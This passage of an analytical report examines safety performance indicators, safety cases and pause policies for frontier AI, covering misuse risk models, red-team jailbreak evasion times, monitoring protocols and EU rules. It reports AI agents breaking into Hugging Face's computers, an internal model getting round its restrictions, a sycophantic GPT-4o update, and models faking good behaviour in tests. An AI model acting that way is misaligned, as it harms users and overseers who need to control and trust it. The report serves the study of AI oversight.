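The uplift is $161 million a year without safeguards and $23 million with them. A developer with a limit of $50 million can release the assistant with safeguards.

The same calculation gives a threshold for the red team's results. The uplift reaches $50 million when the time needed to evade the safeguards falls from 30 days to about 18 for every 30 days of useful work. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the method's purpose as finding which measurements of safeguards to use and what thresholds on them correspond to a given level of risk.

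However, the average evasion time would be a poor indicator. If half of the novices could evade the safeguards immediately and the other half needed 60 days, the average would still be 30 days, but the uplift would be $79 million. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep a distribution of evasion times.

### Which inputs the developer measures

The red team's results are the only direct measurement in the calculation, and even they need some judgement.

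| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Time that novices will invest | Expert judgement |
| Damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
| Requests a novice makes in a given time | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
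| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red team measurements, with expert adjustments and extrapolation |

In the invented example, the threshold of 18 days depends on the experts' estimate of 16 attempts a year. If they had estimated 48 for the same assistant and safeguards, the uplift would be $69 million, the assistant would fail, and the threshold would rise to about 35 days.

Better studies could replace judgment with measurement for some inputs. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. An experiment could compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine, using harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack. This would improve estimates of how likely an attempt is to succeed, but not of how many people will make one.

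Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is better than no model. They prefer cautious inputs, although they warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and unnecessary burdens on companies.

Koopman and Kane's definition requires an indicator to be a measured value. The time needed to evade safeguards qualifies, but the estimated risk only partly does, because most of its inputs are judgements.

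### The signal during deployment

After release, many more people can look for weaknesses, and one of them may publish what they find. The developer in the example therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps the red team working throughout deployment, free to search the internet for new jailbreaks. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer corrects the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

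The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a developer would need. Clymer and colleagues test it with a simulation in which novices start attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available, removing all protection. The risk takes time to rise because attempts last months and those in progress have only just begun to benefit from the jailbreak. With their example inputs, the risk exceeds the limit after three months.

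A month is therefore short enough in that simulation, provided the developer notices the jailbreak in time. If the month starts when an evaluation identifies the problem, as in the safety case, the developer has at most two months to discover the jailbreak. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attempts. If publicity doubled the number of attempts, the limit would be reached sooner.

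The safety case describes the trigger for the one-month period in two ways. In the outline, the period starts when the developer sees risk rising towards the limit, but in the full version it starts when the developer identifies risk above the limit. Under the second wording, the developer could exceed the limit for a month and still keep its promise. The case avoids this only because another claim requires the forecast for one month ahead to stay below the limit, even if the safeguards fail completely.

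Restricting access to the model prevents further help, but people keep the answers they already have, so it is a weaker remedy than taking a fleet of cars off the road. The method also doesn't work for harm that someone could cause within days of finding a jailbreak, a problem that Clymer and colleagues leave open.

The claim that the developer will respond within a month rests on the developer's own policy, which is a promise. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release, and the time a drill takes could serve as an indicator. If a drill took six weeks, the claim would be in doubt before any real jailbreak appeared.

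Much of this signal comes from continued testing of a live system rather than field monitoring in the strict sense. Information from real use arrives when classifiers catch a jailbreak or when somebody reports or publishes one. The developer could use such data for more of the claims. For example, to check the claim that the red team's requests represent what users would ask, it could regularly compare those requests with the harmful ones it blocks and add any new types.

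### The criticism from York

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that work on safety cases for frontier AI uses the term from safety engineering but has adopted too little of the practice. They mainly object that these cases concentrate on whether to deploy a finished model, whereas in other industries the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service.

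They compare this with aircraft. An airliner is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the risk, and tests without a crash are only part of the argument. They say a frontier AI model, by contrast, counts as safe because its developer could not find a problem with it at release.

Feakins and colleagues include the misuse example among the cases that cover development little or not at all. Their point about development is fair, because the example begins with an assistant that already has dangerous capabilities and the argument doesn't cover why the developer trained it that way. An appendix mentions removing dangerous material from the training data, or erasing the knowledge later, but the case uses neither as a safeguard.

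That omission affects the response to a violation. In the invented calculation, suppose the developer had halved the chance of success with an unprotected assistant by filtering the training data. If all the other safeguards failed, the uplift would be $69 million instead of $161 million, which is still above the limit, but the risk would rise more slowly and the developer would have more time to act. Clymer and colleagues doubt how well such methods work, since much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses and people can get round current methods of erasing it.

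The criticism is much weaker for the period after release. Two of the three policies apply during deployment, and the top claim depends on them. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the literature includes continuous monitoring after deployment, and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole lifecycle. However, the misuse example includes little about retiring a model or about what the developer must show before restoring access.

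As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument about two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. They group the controls for each hazard by stage: development, deployment and post-deployment. For weapons, the developer would first ask what the training data contain, then train the model to refuse to help, add further protection, and finally have a named person accept the remaining risk.

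This structure would help engineers decide what to change after a violation, because they could trace a failed safeguard to a choice in training. But the sketch takes its evidence from published research on various systems and does not show how a developer would combine the controls into a risk estimate. The misuse example covers less of the lifecycle but is clearer about when a measurement should lead to action.

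### York's BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that work on frontier AI assesses a model's capabilities apart from any particular setting, whereas harm depends on the people and systems around the model. For instance, a model's explanation of how to make a weapon causes harm only if someone has the intent and resources to use it.

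Their alternative is a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument with four connected parts, which cover ethics, the wider system in which the AI operates, models built for one purpose, and general-purpose models. Capability tests and red-team results belong in the part on general-purpose models, where they support only some of the claims needed for the whole system.

The misuse example partly meets this criticism, because its risk model includes how many people will try to cause harm, what they can spend and how much damage they could do, but it covers only one kind of harm. Identity checks and monitoring of conversations may reduce misuse but leave users with less privacy. The ethics part of the BIG argument would require a claim that this trade-off is acceptable, and the example has none.

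A defined use also makes indicators easier to choose. One system that Habli and colleagues discuss recommends treatment for sepsis, and a known danger is that it will recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. A hospital could count such errors per 1,000 recommendations. The developer of a general-purpose assistant has no equally obvious way to count dangerous errors.

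### No natural unit of exposure

Car safety can be measured per kilometre and aircraft safety per flight. An AI developer could measure harm per query, conversation, user or hour of work, and each gives a different rate. Suppose an assistant gives 100 harmful answers in 100 million queries, or 1 per million. If an update makes the software send five queries for each user request instead of one, the same 100 answers become 0.2 per million, although users are no safer.

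The misuse model uses attempts per year instead of queries. Attempts fit the claim better, but nobody can observe them. Waymo's school bus violations raised a similar problem, since encounters with stopped buses were a better measure than miles, but a car company can film those encounters.

Claims about individual safeguards can still have indicators, because a safeguard's exposure is the number of harmful requests it faces. A developer can't take that number directly from its logs, as it may not recognise the harmful requests that got through. It can instead send the live system test requests that it knows to be harmful and count how many the safeguards stop. This measures only how well the safeguards handle the test requests, so the developer has to update those requests as users' behaviour changes.

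### Adversaries who adapt

People who attack an AI model search for its weaknesses and publish them, which pedestrians don't do with a car's blind spots. A weakness that one person finds can become available to thousands overnight. Attacks are therefore not independent, and last month's failure rate may be a poor guide to next month's. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of harmful requests can still fail completely if people learn how to repeat the ones that get through.

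The time a well-paid red team needs to find a new weakness remains a useful indicator, as long as the developer also reports how many people looked and for how long. A second indicator is the black-market price of jailbreaks. Under the reward scheme in the misuse example, the developer buys jailbreaks if their price falls below what a novice might pay. Since a novice has less than $30,000, the price has a natural threshold. A high price suggests that working jailbreaks are scarce, although it doesn't reflect those that people share for free.

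The developer can also measure how long it takes to fix each weakness. This tests the claim that patching is fast enough, and each report adds data.

### Harm that nobody traces to the model

After a crash, investigators know which car was involved, but an attack planned with an AI assistant's help may be hard to trace to a particular model, because the attacker may never be caught or may have used several. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three sources of information after deployment: data on how a model is integrated and used, data on how people use particular applications, and reports of incidents and impacts. It also describes hidden patterns in a model's output that can identify the model that produced it, but says researchers still need to work out how to standardise such tools, protect privacy, and use the results to assign responsibility.

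Even if an investigator traced an attack to the assistant by finding its answers on the attacker's computer, they would still have to determine whether the attacker could have succeeded without it. In the invented example, half of the expected damage with the protected assistant would have occurred without it.

A count of traced harms is therefore probably too low and can't serve as a reliable upper bound. The check that Ratiu and colleagues proposed for losses that no indicator predicted doesn't work here either, because it requires someone to connect the loss to the system. Indicators work better for claims about events inside the developer's own systems. For example, they can measure how many conversations a human reviewer judges harmful in a random sample that the classifiers passed, and how quickly the company bans an account after repeated warnings.

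### Frequent model changes

UL 4600 requires indicator data to be labeled with the system version they describe. In the misuse example, the model and classifiers may change every day, so a version can be out of date before it has accumulated much data. Users can also connect the model to new tools, which may change what it can do even if the model stays the same.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) finds this problem in Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to the accompanying model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the corresponding danger level. The reviewers object that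 the developer is actively improving some of the underlying abilities because they make its products more useful. They want the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Models are easier to monitor than cars in one respect. A developer can run thousands of test requests on a new version before releasing it, while a car company would need years to repeat its driving record. The developer can therefore use an indicator to check claims such as "this version refuses at least as many harmful requests as the last one" at every release.

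But this works only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues treat that as a separate claim. In 2025 they supported it partly with the judgement that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer has to reassess that claim for each more capable model. Comparing the model's answers to similar requests in tests and in use could reveal a difference, but might miss misbehaviour that occurs only in rare situations.

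### Catastrophes too rare to count

In the invented example, with the assistant's safeguards working, a successful attack happens once every 22 years on average. If all the safeguards failed and stayed broken, one would still happen only about every five years. A developer that waited for the number of attacks to rise would learn about the failure far too late.

The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of 1 in 10 million a year, which is even harder to demonstrate from operation. By the arithmetic that gives 300 million km for the driverless fleet, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit would take about 30 million years of operation without an event. The claim can still guide the analysis, but it can't be tested with operating records.

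Events elsewhere can sometimes test a premise more quickly. Google DeepMind's case assumes that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers counter that severe harm doesn't require stealth, citing the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is less persuasive because the loss falls short of the $1 billion they use to define severe harm.

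A developer can use indicators to track the earlier steps towards a catastrophe, such as how long safeguards resist a red team, how many harmful requests get through, and how fast the developer responds. It usually can't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage one would do, so claims about these rest on expert estimates. The developer can set dates for asking the experts again and record each change in their estimates, so that a reviewer can see whether a lower risk estimate came from better safeguards or from a more optimistic guess.

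## Do developers' policies and the law make deployment depend on such indicators?

Developers' policies and the law mostly do not make deployment depend on safety performance indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on catastrophic risk. Under all three, release depends mainly on what a model can do in tests and on whether the company's own decision-makers consider the safeguards adequate. None of the policies sets a numerical threshold for data from real use at which the company must restrict or withdraw a released model. European law requires monitoring after release and lets the European Commission order a withdrawal, but it leaves the thresholds to developers.

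### Capability thresholds and safeguard thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It has "Critical" capability if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI runs automated tests for these levels and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached them. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the scores alongside other evidence.

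A capability threshold shows when a model needs stronger safeguards, but not whether those safeguards work once people are using the model. To check that, a developer needs a threshold on the safeguards or on the model's behaviour, such as the 18 days of evasion time in the invented misuse example.

For each safeguard, OpenAI promises to identify a way to measure how well it works and "an efficacy threshold". Its suggested measures include how common jailbreaks are in past deployments, how long a known jailbreak stays unpatched, and how fast human monitoring teams detect and stop misuse. All of these would make good safety performance indicators, but OpenAI gives no number for any of them. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

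Most of the numbers in these policies concern capability. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

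OpenAI uses the terms "leading indicator" and "lagging indicator" for its Critical level of self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The lagging indicator relies on observation instead of tests, but it measures the speed of research rather than harm from released models.

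### The three policies compared

The Google DeepMind column describes the company's 2025 policy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Bug bounties, red-teaming and threat intelligence on jailbreaks | Classifiers, human review and investigations | Post-market monitoring |
| Number that field data must meet | None | None published | None |
| What triggers an update | Every 3–6 months, or a significantly more capable model | Evidence that undermines the case for accepting the risk | The company's judgement that monitoring makes one necessary |
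| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Internal safety councils |
| Promise to suspend | Delay in two competitive situations | Halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | General release waits for an approved safety case |

Anthropic comes closest to setting a threshold for a safeguard when it promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it built to block help with weapons. But attackers learn new methods, so a filter as good as the original could still let through more harmful requests next year. Checking the share of harmful test requests that get through against a limit would reveal this.

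Anthropic's risk reports cover its safeguards as well as its models. The company promises to keep its practices in line with each report or to "track and report noteworthy changes", usually in the next one. Reports come out every three to six months and may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. A safeguard that weakened just after one report's cut-off date might therefore not appear in public for about seven months. Anthropic could repair it long before then, but outsiders would not know how long it had been broken. Anthropic must publish earlier if it releases a significantly more capable model or discovers that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but not if a safeguard fails.

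OpenAI promises that if it finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". It sets no deadline for doing so and imposes no restrictions in the meantime.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements. Under the framework, OpenAI records before release why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". A dynamic safety case needs such conditions, but the framework gives no examples, so an outsider can't tell whether they include any measured limits.

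OpenAI's framework defines three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations. This gap is odd because manipulation is the only one of the four risks for which OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which are results in capability tests. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes DeepMind's rule that once a model reaches a threshold, "the response plan will be reviewed and approved" by bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. Of the three policies, only DeepMind's is built around safety cases for release. Field data can lead to an updated case, but the company decides when the data are serious enough to warrant one.

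### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Early policies made stronger promises about stopping. In an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that all three policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

One of the clearest promises was Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced it. Under the version in force since July, it promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

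- Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

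In other cases Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". It added a statement to this effect in April, after readers asked for clarification. According to Anthropic (2026), the company had always been free to pause.

Anthropic says it dropped its pause commitment because risk depends on the whole industry. If one careful company stops while others continue, it argues, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can do less safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped the commitment but notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguard.

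The new conditions are hard to apply because they depend on what competitors have and how well they control it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Both promises apply only when there is clear or strong evidence, so the company may continue if the evidence is uncertain.

The argument about competition is a serious objection to stopping the development of new models for months, but a much weaker one to restricting one released model for a week while engineers repair a safeguard, since a competitor gains little from that. Neither the old pledge nor the new one required such a restriction after a measured failure in use.

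### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes closest to describing an indicator with a fixed response. The company published it in August, after its agents had broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. In the monitoring system it describes, simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more capable automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

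OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity".

Unlike most of the rules for airline engines and nuclear reactors, this one puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The low threshold makes sense because a needless pause wastes a few hours of computing, while an AI agent that has escaped its restrictions can do a lot of damage in that time. If both periods run to their limits, an hour can pass between the first sign and the pause. The system responded faster in a September incident, when it flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert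 three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

OpenAI has since automated part of the response. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. The Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家) adds that this control is part of the computing infrastructure, so it works even if the researchers running a task haven't built in a way to stop it.

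But OpenAI wrote the August rule for training, evaluations and the use of its Astra model with tools, before it released Astra to customers. The rule covers single events but not a slow rise in the rate of harmful answers. "Expected to" is also weaker than "must". Monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20% of the computing used to run the models being monitored, which may be one reason companies hesitate to promise it everywhere.

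### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea of a safety case to model training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, which can also teach it to cheat or get round restrictions.

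This partly answers the criticism from Feakins and colleagues that safety cases for frontier AI begin with a finished model. The word "continuing" also implies that a developer would have to renew its argument as new evidence arrives during a run. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

OpenAI calls such cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. It does not claim that it can already write them to the standard of aviation or nuclear power, but says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. The wording was firmer by November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company has introduced and said that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use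 and from there to release.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the September plan would be enough but thought that full implementation would be "miles ahead" of current practice. The same post reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for AI safety standards by early 2027. Such a body could weaken the argument about competition, because a threshold that applied to all three companies would not put any of them at a disadvantage against the others.

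### How an outside study graded the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the passages that support it, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

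Their benchmark pairs two kinds of indicator, each with its own threshold. A "key risk indicator" measures how dangerous a model could be, and a "key control indicator" measures how well a safeguard works. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one, and if it can't, the company should pause development or deployment. The company should also keep checking after release, because attackers improve even if the model stays the same.

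Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The risk treatment category, which includes continuous monitoring of safeguards against thresholds set in advance, had a median of 21%. A company that combined the best existing promises on every criterion would have scored 54% in that category, so most companies could improve a good deal by copying each other but would still fall well short of the benchmark. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without that limit, it is hard to decide what a safeguard's threshold should be.

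Stelling and colleagues particularly criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which let a company decide later whether to act. They found such phrases attached to significant actions, including pausing development. OpenAI still uses this language in its 2026 governance framework, where it promises to update a model's report "as appropriate" after new evidence has undermined the case for accepting the model's risks.

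The scores measure companies' written policies, not their practice, and a company can monitor its safeguards carefully without promising to. The grading also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work that one of the study's authors led. But the main finding doesn't depend much on the exact percentages, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a number.

### What the EU Code requires after release

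The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It too requires capability thresholds for these tiers but leaves other measures optional, such as the model's behavioural tendencies or estimates of risk.

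Under a separate duty, the developer must monitor its models after release and gather field data that could show that a risk is no longer acceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, analysis of usage logs and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable models.

For each model, the developer gives the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include a change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and the discovery that earlier tests were misleading.

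If the developer plans a change that would undermine the justification, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If something else undermines the justification, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment, and then five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

For its most capable models, a developer must also provide an update at least every six months. According to OpenAI's summary, no update is needed if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the developer plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable comparison. The first exception is unhelpful for safeguards, because a new jailbreak can spread while the model stays the same. In that case, only the general duty to respond when a justification is undermined applies.

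The Code sets firmer deadlines for serious incidents. They run from the time the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

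The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Such incidents are lagging indicators with a threshold of one event, which triggers a report rather than a restriction on deployment. As with all counts of harm from AI models, an incident is missed if nobody connects the harm to the model, and the reporting deadlines then don't begin.

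Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. If the risks become unacceptable, signatories must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. This links deployment to safety more directly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's own policies do, but the developer still chooses and applies the criteria.

### What the Commission can order

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the model's code if necessary. It can then require a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

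A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The Act sets no numerical trigger for these orders. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the Union. It thus has about as much discretion as the California DMV had with Cruise and Waymo. The Commission could still make an indicator binding in an individual case by accepting a commitment that includes it, such as a maximum time for patching known jailbreaks.

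California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because they could more easily violate "we will suspend access if more than 1% of harmful test requests succeed" than "we will respond as appropriate."

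### How much should a policy fix in advance?

Companies have reasons besides avoiding fines to keep their wording flexible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* attributes a lack of stable scientific consensus to how fast the technology changes. A number chosen under those conditions may soon be wrong. Anthropic's experience supports this. The company once required comprehensive evaluations every three months, found that the schedule pushed teams to test often instead of improving their methods, and extended the interval to six months. The person who led the 2026 rewrite of its policy likewise felt, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

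Indicators can also miss failures that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing "novel failures" that its existing tests had not captured. A policy that allowed a pause only when a listed metric crossed its threshold would have been worse than one that relied on judgement.

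But that is a reason to allow pauses beyond those in the policy, not to leave out the ones a company can foresee. Fixed terms also make it possible to tell when a company has missed them. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. The delay probably did no harm, but the company could identify, disclose and explain it only because the policy had set a date, which a requirement to update "as appropriate" does not do.

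Companies can also revise fixed terms later. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July 2026 and recorded both changes in a public log. A company could treat a safeguard's threshold the same way. For instance, it might promise to limit access to the affected functions if a known jailbreak stays unpatched for 14 days, unless a named executive publishes reasons for keeping them open. If the 14-day limit proved wrong, the company could change it for the next incident and explain why.

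## What has led AI developers to roll back or suspend models?

In most cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, people noticed a problem, judged it serious and stopped the model. Neither company has reported stopping a model because a measurement from real use crossed a preset limit. OpenAI came closest in August 2026, when it slowed work on its Astra model because of a limit on what a model can do in tests.

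Suspending a released model takes it away from its users, while pausing training affects only future models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and that by Sunday its staff could tell from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, confirms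 that free users had the old version back on 29 April, before paid users.

Before its launch, the update generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

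A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test then judged the model by the same kind of rating, so flattery could improve its results. User approval was an ordinary performance metric, like how smoothly a car corners, and did not test a claim about safety.

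OpenAI could have measured sycophancy in GPT-4o directly. Its staff had discussed the problem for a while, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the tests before launch measured it. The company has since added such tests. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is a rough measure or the testers' opinion.

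The rollback carried little risk because the old version had been in use until a few days earlier. OpenAI did not publish a condition for bringing the update back. It has not said how many people used the faulty version, although its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. Three days later it suspended both for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement from the day of the suspension, which said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern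 in detail.

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the government about how serious this was. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. If those results are right, the jailbreak added little to the risk, because uplift in the misuse model of Clymer and colleagues includes only help beyond what people can already get.

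Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the change. The 99% figure could serve as a threshold for this one technique, but it provides little information about undiscovered jailbreaks.

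Anthropic complains that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale for rating a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Similarly, when American nuclear regulators grade inspection findings, people judge the severity but the grade determines the minimum response.

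### Internal access to a long-running model

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had also suspended a model that only its own staff could use. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and it sometimes got round its restrictions during limited internal use. OpenAI says it found the problems by monitoring the model's use, but it does not say who noticed them, when, or how long the model kept running afterwards.

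Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause a session. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention since.

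Replaying past failures is a good restart test because it targets the original problem without waiting for new incidents. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of replays or the share of actions caught. A small test is weak evidence because a monitor that caught all 20 unwanted actions in a test could still miss up to 14% of such actions, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay.

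OpenAI has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt work less often, and says this has not weakened them. In the example of the taxiing aircraft, a similar wish for efficiency led to practical drift. OpenAI could check for such drift by repeating the replay test after each adjustment and comparing the result with the one that justified the restart, but it does not say whether it does this.

### OpenAI's August pause

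OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during an evaluation in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

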